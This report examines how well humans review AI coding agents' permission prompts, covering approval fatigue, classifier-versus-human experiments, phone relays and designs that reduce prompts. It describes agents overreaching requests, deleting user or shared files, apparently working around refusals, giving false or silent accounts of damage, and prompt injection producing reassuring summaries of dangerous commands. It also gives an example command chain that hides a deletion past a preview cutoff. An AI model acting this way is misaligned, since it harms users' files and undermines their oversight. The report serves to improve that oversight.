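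Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but it takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click reflexively. They may well do so, but an approval rate can't prove it. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would refuse only that command and approve the other 99.9%, a higher rate than either of Anthropic's figures.

The number of refusals doesn't show how often people stop dangerous commands either, because people also refuse harmless ones. The table shows four imaginary reviewers who each answer 1,000 prompts, one of which is for a dangerous command.

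| Reviewer | Harmless commands refused | Dangerous command | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks only for danger and always finds it | 0 | Refused | 99.9% |
| Approves everything | 0 | Approved | 100% |
| Finds the danger and often dislikes the agent's approach | 30 | Refused | 96.9% |
| Often dislikes the agent's approach but misses the danger | 30 | Approved | 97.0% |

The last two reviewers have almost the same approval rate, though only one of them protects the files. Real users also step in for many reasons. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers why they intervene while an agent works. A misunderstood task was named by 65% and changes beyond the request by 51%, but only 34% named a risky or destructive command.

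The rise from 93% to 97% is just as hard to interpret, because users may have become less attentive between March and August, or the agent may have proposed fewer commands they disliked. Anthropic doesn't say which users or which period either figure covers.

The 39% for plans shows that the same product's users do refuse things, but the gap between 3% and 39% could arise without any difference in attention. A plan covers many steps, and a user may reject all of it over one. If a user objects to 3% of steps, each independently of the others, they will reject 39% of 16-step plans. To measure attention, researchers have to show people a command that the researchers know is dangerous and count how many refuse it.

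### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic published an experiment on this question on 7 August 2026. Through a research company, it hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew as a coding study. They used Claude Code in an environment built for the experiment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The research company recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so nothing dangerous ran even if the tester approved it. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode's permission classifier.

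The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers refused six that the classifier allowed. By subtraction, the testers and the classifier both stopped 137 commands and both allowed 110.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
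| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Chance plays little part in these totals. With this many testers, the margin of error is about two percentage points either way.

The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so they would have done little to make up for its mistakes. If either could have stopped a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, barely more than the classifier alone. The testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5.2% of those it missed. If the two kinds of error were unrelated, the testers would have caught about 16 of the missed commands. Perhaps some commands looked harmless to both, but Anthropic's article gives no examples, so readers can't check.

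Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

The decline fits approval fatigue, but it explains only part of the result. Even early in a session, about 83% of testers approved the command. Going by these figures, a gate that asked less often might have kept testers near 17%, but something other than the number of prompts would have had to change for most of them to refuse. (Some may have brought the habit with them, since clicking through prompts is common in other software too.)

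### Would people take more care with their own files?

Anthropic sells the product that contains the classifier, paid for the experiment, and published it to support the new default. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, reports that before the article appeared, an Anthropic employee claimed on stage that the main risks were "far lower than the average human reviewer". This doesn't make the counts wrong, but the company with the most to gain from the result chose the commands, the setting and the comparison.

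The setting probably made testers less careful than they would be at home. They lose nothing by approving the deletion of a practice folder, and those who want to finish a paid session have a reason to keep approving commands. Ana would presumably look harder at a command that names her own photos.

The testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, which would have made them more careful. The planted commands were "clearly dangerous", whereas real mistakes are often harder to see. In one incident from Anthropic's internal log, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work in a code repository. The agent deleted branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only those on their own machine. A reviewer could not see anything wrong with that command without knowing which branches the user meant.

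These influences work in opposite directions, and the study can't show which is stronger. But even if concern for their own files made people three times as likely to refuse, they would stop only 41% of such commands.

Each tester saw only one planted command. This is realistic, because dangerous commands are rare in ordinary work too. But it means the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people rather than the same people over time. Anthropic doesn't say whether the timing of the command was random for each tester. If it wasn't, the testers who had answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

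The late group was also fairly small. If the refusal rate was never higher than 17% at any point in a session, an overall rate of 13.6% means that the group with the 5% rate had at most about 300 testers. The 5% would then be based on 15 refusals or fewer.

The comparison with the classifier has two weaknesses. The classifier was instructed to look for dangerous actions, but the testers weren't. This reflects daily use, when people are focused on their task, but it doesn't measure how well they can judge commands when they try. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers and the classifier refused during the study, and a classifier that blocked everything would score 100%. The real classifier is far from blocking everything, since Anthropic measured false alarms on 0.4% of 10,000 tool calls by its own employees in March, but that test used an earlier version and covered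 different work.

The same March article reports a test of the classifier on 52 real dangerous actions from employees' sessions. Anthropic found these actions because the employee had refused them or because someone flagged them afterwards. The classifier missed 17% of them. The refusals show that people stopped some dangerous actions in real work, and people may catch more of what a classifier misses than the six in the experiment suggest. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, also cites an outside test, AmPermBench, in which automated permission systems missed some overreaching actions when the user's request was deliberately ambiguous.

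Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in sessions from real projects in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database. In auto mode, the share was 2.4%. These users had something to lose, and the comparison still favours the classifier. But users chose their own mode, so those who approved by hand may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they would shift if the safety systems flagged the two modes differently.

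The experiment shows that a prompt doesn't guarantee that anyone has assessed the command, because 910 people approved one they should have refused. It also gives good reason to prefer the classifier to a distracted user when the danger is plain. It doesn't show that 13.6% is the rate in ordinary work, or that a classifier does better than someone who reads every command carefully. Anthropic doesn't claim the latter, and in August it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

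### When people stop more

Human reviewers did much better in Yan's own experiment, run independently in August 2026. The 113 participants had no professional software background. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions, and the assigned tasks required 11 of them. The other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the participant had asked for.

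Yan reports that 34 of the participants had to approve or deny every action. They blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and approved 94.1% of the required ones, so they were clearly telling the two apart rather than refusing at random.

Several differences could explain why Yan's participants did much better than Anthropic's testers. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, with the amount, recipient or data involved, so nobody had to decipher a shell command. Participants answered 18 prompts rather than 50 or more. Supervising was their only task, so they had no coding to do between prompts. More than a third of the actions were overreach, so participants soon had reason to expect more.

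Approval rates depend heavily on how many of the actions are overreach. Yan's 34 reviewers approved about 73% of all actions. If they judged just as well but only one action in 1,000 was overreach, they would approve about 94%, close to the 93% that Anthropic reported in March. Reviewers who approve 93% of actions could therefore still be stopping well over half of what they should. In practice, people would probably judge less well if overreach were that rare, because they would stop expecting it.

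Overreach isn't always dangerous either. When the assistant wanted to phone the airport to confirm a flight, 30 of the 34 people approved, although nobody had asked for the call. Only 12 let it permanently delete an old work timesheet. They seem to have considered an action's possible harm as well as whether they had requested it. The day was simulated, so a wrong answer had no real consequences for them.

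Fewer prompts didn't make Yan's participants stricter. In a second group of 44, a model handled eight of the required actions and sent the other ten actions, including all the overreach, to the participants. They blocked 53.9% of the overreach, slightly less than the people who saw all 18 prompts. A session of 18 prompts may be too short for fatigue to matter.

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied a different hazard, dark patterns, which are designs that steer people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make, such as putting an extra in the shopping basket in advance. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for the dark pattern when they supervised an agent that operated the website for them. But they had to divide their attention between the agent's written plan and its actions on the page, and one participant never saw the alternatives to a product because the agent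 had already clicked on one.

People can also pay attention and still miss the problem. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken, and sometimes wrong without producing an error. The researchers recorded where participants looked, among other signals. Participants were often highly confident when they missed the silent defects. They ran generic checks that couldn't have revealed the fault, or saw evidence of it and misread it.

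These were finished pieces of work, not commands awaiting approval. But the same thing could happen at a prompt for `python3 tidy.py`, because the command doesn't show what the script does, no matter how slowly Ana reads it.

### How developers say they decide

In their survey, Salerno and colleagues found that 47.7% of respondents believe they read permission requests carefully. Many look at only one part of a request, with 31.8% checking the file it names and 25.2% focusing on the command or title. Most respondents (76.6%) said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully than others, and 23.4% said they would never let an agent delete files.

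These answers are hard to reconcile with how Anthropic's testers behaved. The surveys could still be accurate for real work, because the testers were different people and a practice environment gives less reason for care. But people tend to describe themselves as more careful than they are. Without logs of what the survey respondents approved, nobody can tell how much each explanation contributes.

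In August and September 2026, Wu and colleagues asked developers how often they approve seven types of action without close review. They recruited through social media, mainly LinkedIn, and through Prolific, a service that supplies paid research participants. Of the 203 respondents, 64% answered "often" or "very often" for at least one type. For individual types, the share ranged from 21%, for reading passwords and other sensitive files, to 36%, for using the internet and connected services. Destructive commands were one of the seven types, so at least a fifth of those who rated them said they often approve them without close review.

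Even among developers who carefully review most or all of the code that an agent writes, 61% often approve at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers. A difference that small could be due to chance. Developers can return to code after it is written, but they have to predict a command's effect in the middle of other work. Developers who inspect diffs, which show line by line what has changed in a file, were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands, without close review.

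Developers who knew about the risks weren't more cautious either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could have affected both how many incidents they heard of and how much they approved. But one of Salerno's interviewees said they had become more cautious after reading "horror stories". Wu and colleagues surveyed developers only once, so their data can't show whether such stories changed anyone's habits.

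Wu and colleagues accept that approving a familiar, low-risk command without close review can be sensible. Their survey relies on what people remember, and they didn't ask about saved rules that prevent some prompts from appearing.

### Trust, habit or a deadline?

A developer who has approved the same command fifty times may trust the agent, may have stopped reading the prompts, or may be behind on a deadline. Each of these needs a different remedy, but you can't tell from a log of approvals which one applies.

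Salerno and colleagues found all of these reasons among practitioners. Trust based on experience is common, with 31.8% of survey respondents watching an agent less closely once it has proved reliable. Others described habit, including one interviewee who worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after noticing that the requests were all similar. In the survey, 33.6% said they had become less careful with permission requests over time, and the researchers think the true figure is probably higher.

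People under deadline pressure can skip review altogether. One interviewee with three hours to finish a task described reading nothing, testing the result and shipping it. Another often approves requests without much thought when in a rush. This has little to do with the number of earlier prompts, so a person with a deadline might approve even the only prompt of the day without reviewing it.

Reading every prompt also takes time. Yan's reviewers took about eight seconds per action, and at that pace, reading 1,000 prompts to find one dangerous command takes more than two hours. That is worthwhile if the command would have erased a month of work, but skimming is reasonable if it would have deleted files that a backup could restore in five minutes. Most people never make this calculation, and they can't make it well because they don't know how often their agent proposes something dangerous.

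Some developers have shifted their attention from individual commands to other parts of the work. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found four kinds of oversight: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work, and reviewing the result. A developer who corrects the plan and checks the result may be supervising seriously even if they approve every command in between.

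According to Anthropic figures reported in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, new users let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, while users with 750 sessions do so more than 40% of the time. Over the same range, interruptions rise from about 5% to 9% of turns. The newsletter interprets this as a deliberate shift from approving each action to monitoring the agent.

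That may be right, but the figures don't count how many dangerous commands either group stops. We would also expect people to interrupt more often when they have fewer prompts to reject. And monitoring helps more when the agent rewrites the wrong file, which a developer can restore, than when it completes a deletion before anyone can interrupt it.

### Why repeated prompts lose attention

Psychologists call the underlying mechanism habituation, which means that people respond less and less to something that keeps returning without consequences. Permission prompts provide almost ideal conditions for it because they appear in the same place with the same layout, people answer them all with the same key, and bad consequences are rare.

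Repeated exposure to security warnings can reduce the attention people pay to them, according to 2018 work by Vance and colleagues that combined brain scans, eye tracking and field experiments (as cited by Salerno and colleagues). A 2015 brain-imaging study by Anderson and colleagues found that warnings that change their appearance reduced this habituation (as cited by Wu and colleagues). This suggests that people stop noticing warnings partly because they look the same, not only because there are many of them. Studies of browser warnings also found that presentation affects how people respond.

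Habituation and missing knowledge need different remedies. A new colour or layout might make Ana look at a prompt again, but it wouldn't explain what `chmod 777` does. Research on Android permission screens found that users often didn't understand them, as well as often not paying attention to them. Testers who approved a dangerous command early in Anthropic's experiment may have read it without understanding it, and the article has no data to distinguish them from testers who never looked.

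The prompts also may not have caused the later decline in that experiment. Testers who had answered 50 prompts had probably been working for longer, and people tire of any task. To separate the effect of prompts from the effect of time, researchers could have everyone work for the same time, randomly assign some to see few prompts and others many, and plant the dangerous command at the same minute. Wu and colleagues say future studies should test the hypothesis that review gets worse as requests accumulate in a session.

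Better agents could make people worse at catching dangerous commands. Wu and colleagues cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in 1983 that the less often an automated industrial system fails, the less practice its operators get at catching failures. If an agent proposes one dangerous command in 100, Ana soon learns to look for them. If it proposes one in 10,000 and she answers 50 prompts a day, she meets one about every 200 days, after approving thousands of harmless commands and learning to expect nothing else. She will still suffer less harm overall than with the worse agent, unless her attention falls faster than the danger does.

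### What a refusal achieves

A tester in Anthropic's experiment had to refuse only once, but in real work the agent may propose the same deletion again in another form, and the person has to refuse every version.

Suppose an agent tries three routes to the same harmful result, and each needs approval. If a person has a 59.6% chance of stopping each attempt, the rate for Yan's reviewers, and the attempts are independent, they stop all three 21% of the time. If the chance of stopping each attempt is 13.6%, they stop all three 0.25% of the time. The true chances should be higher, because a person who has just refused a deletion will be on guard for the next one. But they fall if the second version is harder to recognise, for example because the agent has moved the deletion into a script.

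One of Salerno's interviewees refused several requests from Codex while debugging in a mode in which the agent was supposed to ask first. After a while, Codex stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee felt that it had found a way around the refusals. Salerno and colleagues note that an agent that continues after a refusal hasn't necessarily bypassed it, and may have found a route the user would have accepted. The interviewee complained that they couldn't tell which had happened.

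A record of the commands would have made it possible to answer that question, at least afterwards. In Salerno's survey, 57.9% of respondents wanted a lasting log of what the agent does, but few developers seem to keep one. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 20% said they log or audit their agents' actions.

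## What does a reviewer lose by answering later and from elsewhere?

As of November 2026, there seems to be no published experiment that compares immediate with delayed approval of an agent's commands. Whether Ana would judge `rm -r ~/old-project` worse from a café than at her desk therefore has to be inferred from studies of related questions.

The nearest experiment, *When Should Users Check?* (2025), compared checks at intermediate steps of a task with a single check at the end, which the researchers considered the usual practice. Salerno and colleagues report that the 48 participants preferred the intermediate checks, because one early error can spread through the later steps and force a restart. This preference is about when in a task the agent asks, and it doesn't show how well someone judges the same command half an hour later.

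### How much of the command reaches the phone

When Claude Code relays a permission prompt to a phone, it cuts the preview of the command to 200 characters, according to Anthropic (copy of 30 May 2026). `rm -r ~/old-project` fits easily, but a chain of commands may not:

```sh
cd ~/reports && mkdir -p summary && du -sh ~/Downloads ~/Documents ~/Pictures ~/Videos ~/Music > summary/sizes.txt && sort -rh summary/sizes.txt > summary/largest.txt && head -n 20 summary/largest.txt && rm -r ~/old-project
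```

The first 204 characters produce a harmless report on folder sizes. The deletion comes after that, so the preview would leave it out.

Ana might not see the preview. The channel's developer decides what to send, and Anthropic's sample code sends the tool's name and a description of the call but not the preview. For shell commands, the description is the model's own summary, or the command itself if the model gave none. Her phone could therefore show a request to run Bash with the summary "Report the largest folders" and instructions for replying. At the terminal, she would also see the command.

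A prompt's text can also be false, for example when planted instructions lead the model to describe a dangerous command reassuringly. One of Joshi's requirements is that a prompt should show the harness's own reason for asking first. Hermes's warning "recursive delete" is such a reason, because Hermes derives it from the command, not from the model's summary.

### What the command leaves out

Ana may learn little about a command's effects even from reading it in full. The effects can depend on code that the command doesn't show, as with `python3 tidy.py`, and on how the shell interprets special characters.

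Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, give the example of `cargo build`, which compiles a Rust-language project. If the project uses a malicious package, the package's build script can read the user's SSH key, which gives access to other machines, and change the user's shell settings. The prompt would show only an ordinary build command. In one incident they collected, an agent tried to delete a file named `~` and deleted the user's home directory instead, because the shell replaces an unquoted `~` with that directory's path. To catch this, a reviewer would have to know both what the agent meant to do and how the shell would interpret the command.

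Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from GitHub. Problems with user review were among the causes in 105 of them. In 80 reports, commands were approved automatically, and in 31, the prompt didn't tell the user enough to judge the command. These add up to 111, so six reports must fall into both groups.

These numbers can't be used to estimate how often an uninformative prompt leads to harm. People report failures, not the prompts that worked, and 83 of the 290 reports describe a weakness without any demonstrated damage. Clearer prompts also wouldn't have directly helped in the cases with automatic approval, where users saw no prompts. But Zhong and colleagues argue that frequent, uninformative prompts drive people to approve everything, so clearer ones might have kept some users from doing so.

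The missing information probably matters more when a prompt arrives on a phone than at a terminal, though the study doesn't separate the two. Ana can open `tidy.py` at her desk before she approves `python3 tidy.py`, but from a café she usually has to decide without reading it or wait until she gets home.

Ana is also less likely to notice damage soon after it happens. In the incidents and demonstrated attacks where Zhong and colleagues knew when the user found out, the user noticed at once 83% of the time. Ana can't see her files from the café, so she depends on what the agent reports. Where the agent's reaction was known, in 68% of cases it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and in another 11% it gave a false account, so a message saying that the clean-up succeeded is weak evidence that it did.

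### The steps that led to the request

Some commands look harmless until the reviewer knows what happened earlier. Suppose the agent moved Ana's photos into `~/old-project` at noon to sort them, and at 12:04 it asks to delete that folder. She would have approved the same request yesterday. At the terminal, the earlier move might still be on the screen, but the message on her phone shows only the deletion.

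Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much such history helps. In one example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. A vendor's note contains planted instructions, and the agent copies the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the reviewer can recognise the violation only by connecting the file with the earlier copying.

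Eighty volunteers each used one of four interfaces to decide on 12 requests, half of which broke a restriction the user had set.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's restriction and a log of all steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
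| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The message in Anthropic's sample code most resembles the first row. Adding the preview would bring it closer to the second, at least for short commands. A user who has followed the session at the terminal is closer to the third row, though they may have forgotten or never read some of the steps.

The log interface added both the history and the user's original restriction, so the experiment can't show which helped more. This matters on phones, where a 12-step log is hard to read but a reminder such as "You asked the agent to keep all photos" fits on one line.

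The fourth interface shows the restriction word for word, the exact action, and a sentence describing what the action would do. For `report.csv`, that sentence explains that the file was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The reviewer decides whether that breaks the restriction and can follow a link to check the recorded steps. Reviewers were faster with this interface than with the log, but its safety advantage is uncertain. After adjustment, it reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points relative to the log, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. For violations that depended on several linked steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 with each interface.

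The experiment used office tasks rather than shell commands, and only 20 people tried each interface. Half of the requests were violations, so participants had much more reason to be suspicious than Ana has. The results suggest what a reviewer loses when the message is short, but they don't measure the effect of waiting, because nobody had to answer late.

A complete record wouldn't fully make up for having missed the session either. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the evidence about one decision is usually scattered across messages, tool results and files. In one example, an agent that is tidying up deletes saved data the user had required it to keep. Sun and colleagues tested models, not people, as reviewers. In most settings, the models found the important decisions more reliably when a program had first grouped the related evidence than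 when they read the original record. If Ana received the whole transcript, she might still have to piece the evidence together herself, and on a smaller screen.

### Picking up the task again

Psychologists use the term "resumption lag" for the time a person needs to resume a task after an interruption. Experiments generally find that it grows with the length and difficulty of the interruption. Most of this research is about people who return to their own work and have to remember what they were doing. Ana returns to work that the agent did while she was away. Some of it is new to her, so she first has to find out which folders the agent measured and why it chose `~/old-project`.

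Developers describe this kind of reconstruction as hard even without a phone. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 58% found it very or extremely demanding to track changes across files, sessions or agents, and 59% said the same of understanding and reviewing code they hadn't written. The conversation that would explain a request may also be gone. Of the respondents, 37% often restarted sessions that had become too long or confused, and 25% often lost progress after the agent's context was unexpectedly reset. If this happened during Ana's lunch, she couldn't usefully ask the agent why it had made the request. The survey covers supervision in general, so it doesn't show how much harder it is from a phone.

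A request also interrupts whatever the approver is doing when it arrives. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, argue that one task, such as reorganising the code that handles logins, can produce dozens of prompts, each making the developer switch between their own work and the agent's. Their position paper doesn't measure how much this switching disrupts the developer's work. If the disruption is substantial, Ana may do better to finish her own task before she opens the message.

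### Could a later answer be a better one?

Answering later could improve the review in some cases. An agent waiting at the terminal puts pressure on the user to be quick, and one of Salerno's interviewees complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". If Ana instead gets a single message at lunch, and the agent can carry on with other work in the meantime, she has little reason to hurry.

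People seem to review unexpected requests and early prompts more carefully, so Ana's only request of the day might also get more thought at lunch than it would as the fiftieth prompt of the morning.

However, the studies behind this didn't test delay. A message can reach Ana while she is running for a train, and then she has less information and less time. A rare request may get more attention because it is rare, but it would be just as rare at the terminal. Attention also doesn't supply missing facts. In Yan's experiment, people who decided on every action and had no other work still let about 40% of the overreach through.

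The evidence so far gives more reason to worry about missing information than about delay. Hossain and colleagues observed more unsafe approvals when reviewers saw less, whereas waiting could make decisions better or worse. Someone who answers an hour later but can see the restriction and the relevant history may well do better than someone who answers at once without them.

An experiment could test this by randomly assigning people to answer the same planted requests immediately, after half an hour or the next morning. Half of each group would get only a short phone message, and the other half would also get the history. This could separate the effect of the delay from that of the missing information. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) lists useful measures for handovers from an agent to a person, including how long the person takes to acknowledge the handover and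 to be competently in control, what information they receive, and what the agent does during the delay.

### Answering several requests together

Someone who answers later can deal with several requests at once. In the earlier model with a 30-minute timeout, putting the four deletions into one message raises the chance that Ana answers them all in time from 59% to 87.5%, because she only has to reply once. She can also compare the folders and may notice that `~/old-photos` doesn't belong with the others.

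Batches work only for commands the model can propose before seeing any of their results. If the second deletion depends on how much space the first one frees, the agent has to ask twice. An "allow all" button would also make it easy for Ana to read the first command and approve the other three without reading them.

If a reviewer allows three deletions and refuses one, the harness has to apply each answer to the right command. LangChain, an open-source library for building agents, has a review mode that presents all the calls from one model turn together. *When Routine Operations Break Architectural Pattern Relationships in LLM Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports that this mode records a refusal only as a message and relies on a later routing step to hold back the refused call. This worked when calls took the normal route, but it failed four times in six workflows that sent calls directly to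 the tools. Three calls ran before anyone had been asked, and one ran after the refusal had arrived. LangChain's other mode reviews calls one at a time and applies each answer at the point where the call would run.

### A night of unanswered requests

Suppose four agents work for Ana from eleven at night until seven in the morning, and each needs approval six times per hour of work. She is asleep and answers no requests. What she finds in the morning depends on whether an unanswered request blocks its agent and whether the request expires.

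| Does a request block its agent? | Expiry | Requests made | Waiting at seven | Effect on the night's work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 192 | 192 | The agents do whatever doesn't depend on an answer |
| Yes | None | 4 | 4 | Each agent stops after about ten minutes |
| No | 30 minutes | 192 | About 12 | The harness denies about 180 requests |
| Yes | 30 minutes | About 48 | About 3 | Each agent works for about two of the eight hours |

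The 192 requests come from 4 agents each making 6 requests an hour for 8 hours. With a 30-minute expiry, only the 12 from the last half hour are still open (24 an hour × 0.5 hours). In the last row, each agent works for about ten minutes, waits half an hour for the denial, and starts again, so it spends three-quarters of the night waiting.

If all 192 requests are waiting, Ana needs 96 minutes to answer them at 30 seconds each, or 16 minutes at five seconds each. Five seconds is barely enough to read a command and leaves no time to look anything up. At the median speeds in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the queue would take about 52 minutes with short descriptions and a little over two hours with the full log. The full log led to fewer unsafe approvals, but it would take up most of her morning, and she may be tempted to go back to the short descriptions.

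The queue also has the problems of both late and frequent answers. The oldest request is eight hours old, so the files it affects may have changed. Ana would answer 142 of the 192 requests after her fiftieth, and at that stage Anthropic's testers refused only about 5% of dangerous commands.

Expiry shortens the queue, but it removes requests by age, regardless of importance. The 12 that Ana finds are the most recent. If an agent asked at two in the morning to delete a folder that was filling the disk, that request has expired, while a trivial one from 6:50 is still waiting.

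When requests block without expiring, the reviewer has only four decisions to make and can spend several minutes on each. But she has lost nearly a whole night of the agents' work, and they will send new requests about ten minutes after she answers.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes treating a reviewer's time as a limited capacity. The owner limits requests to the number one person can review properly in a given period, with separate limits for different levels of risk. If the agents exceed the limit, the system has to slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. If Ana is willing to review for 20 minutes each morning and takes 30 seconds per request, her capacity is 40 requests. The four agents would reach it after an hour and 40 minutes, at about twenty to one, and the system would then pause some of them or send requests to Ben, if he is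 awake.

The proposal also recommends tracking the age of the queue, approvals per hour and time spent on each request, and planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. If Ana cleared all 192 requests in 16 minutes, her rate would be 720 an hour, which should be reason enough to check what she had approved.

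## How can fewer requests reach a person?

Ana has time to review 40 requests each morning, but her four agents can produce 192 in a night. She could let the agents do more inside a sandbox, approve a plan instead of every step, have them ask only before actions that are hard to undo, or have a model answer most requests for her.

Wang and colleagues compared such designs as of April 2026, drawing on 59 papers, 21 agent products and 26 security plugins. Fifteen of the products ask for approval while the agent works. The survey describes the following ways to ask for approval less often.

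| Design | Questions it removes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| "Always allow" | Later ones about matching commands | Each click widens what runs unasked |
| Sandbox | Those about actions inside the boundary | Someone has to set the boundary correctly |
| Plan approval | Those about single steps | The user sees less detail |
| Permission for a whole session | Nearly all | Little or no protection |
| Screening by risk | Those about low-risk actions | No product used it, according to the survey |

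According to Wang and colleagues, screening by risk was the only design that promised both few questions and strong protection. Their example was RTBAS, a research system that stopped every targeted attack in controlled experiments and made the agent only 2% less useful.

The survey's claim that no product screens by risk is out of date. Anthropic described Claude Code's auto mode in March, and OpenAI released a similar reviewer for Codex in late April. OpenClaw had announced one by the end of May, and by November a model also screened dangerous commands in Hermes by default. The survey also states that no deployed system relies on a language model alone to decide whether an action is safe, but Claude Code's auto mode now does this for most shell commands that its fixed rules don't decide.

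### Making the question unnecessary

If the owner accepts anything the agent might do inside a sandbox, actions that stay inside it don't need approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of Codex use at OpenAI, in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would have interrupted the user in manual mode.

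Wang and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that sandboxing cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%. If Ana's agents did similar work, sandboxing would leave about 31 of her 192 requests, which she could answer in one morning.

However, somebody has to maintain the boundary. Anthropic says that each new capability must be configured and that anything requiring the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. At OpenAI, many blocked actions were routine network calls or simple Python scripts. Trębacz and colleagues report that frustrated users switched to full access or wrote very broad rules. A sizeable minority allowed every command that begins with `python`, and one configuration file always allowed `codex exec --yolo`, which starts a second Codex with no sandbox and no approvals.

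OpenAI's *Auto-review* (copy of 26 May 2026) advises users to first adjust what Codex may do without review if too many harmless actions need it. For example, they can add a scratch folder to the area where Codex may write, or allow a narrow command such as `cargo test`.

If the boundary is too wide, the agent can act without asking when the owner would have wanted to be asked. Wang and colleagues trace the deletion of a production database by Replit's coding agent in July 2025 to a sandbox that allowed writes to production during a development task. Ana could avoid most questions about her disk by making her whole home directory writable, but the agent could then delete her photos without asking.

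### Approving a plan

In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files, runs commands to explore, and writes a plan. It normally can't edit the project until the user approves the plan. According to Anthropic (copy of 24 November 2026), the user can first edit the plan in a text editor, then choose to continue in auto mode, approve each edit by hand, or keep planning.

Approving the plan mainly determines what checks the later steps; it doesn't approve a list of commands. In auto mode, the classifier checks those steps. If the user started the session with bypass permissions enabled, the first option instead turns off further prompts for the session.

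Suppose Ana approves a plan to "free 20 GB by deleting projects untouched for two years", and the agent later counts `~/old-photos` as a project. The harness can't check the deletion against the plan by comparing text, because the plan doesn't name any folders. A plan that lists exact paths would allow this check, but the agent can write one only after examining the disk, and may have to change it when a step fails.

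Some products request approval again after the work is done. Devin, a coding agent, has one checkpoint for the plan and another for the finished code, according to Wang and colleagues. The later checkpoint works well for code because a team can reject the code before adding it to the project, but a checkpoint after `rm` would come when the files were already deleted.

The evidence for plan approval is indirect. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, but that figure alone doesn't prove they read plans more carefully than commands. Planning is at least a good time to clarify vague instructions. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers wanted the agent to pause when instructions were ambiguous, and Wang and colleagues cite a study in which clarifying questions improved task success by up to 74%.

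Developers also want to hear when the agent abandons the plan. Of those who step in because agents change more than they asked for, 59% wanted a check-in at that point, compared with 34% of the others.

Plan mode can surprise a user who expects it to be harmless. By default, if auto mode is available, the classifier reviews most exploratory shell commands and Claude Code runs the ones it approves, so a mistaken approval could let a command change something. Shift+Tab normally leaves plan mode, but while the approval prompt is open, it approves the plan.

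### Sorting actions by what they could damage

Owners can have agents ask only about actions that are hard to undo or affect other people. Anthropic grades harm on a scale that combines both factors. Overwriting a scratch file in the local workspace scores 0, deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. The actions Ana's agents might take also differ in these two ways.

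| Action | Can Ana undo it? | Who could be affected? |
|---|---|---|
| Create a folder called `summary` | Yes | Ana |
| Move `~/old-project` to the trash | Yes, until something empties the trash | Ana and Ben |
| `rm -r ~/old-project` | Only from a backup | Ana and Ben |
| Email a report to a client | No | Ana and the client |

If the agent had to ask only about irreversible actions, it would not send the last two requests. If it also always moved folders to the trash first, it would not need to ask about the deletion right away either.

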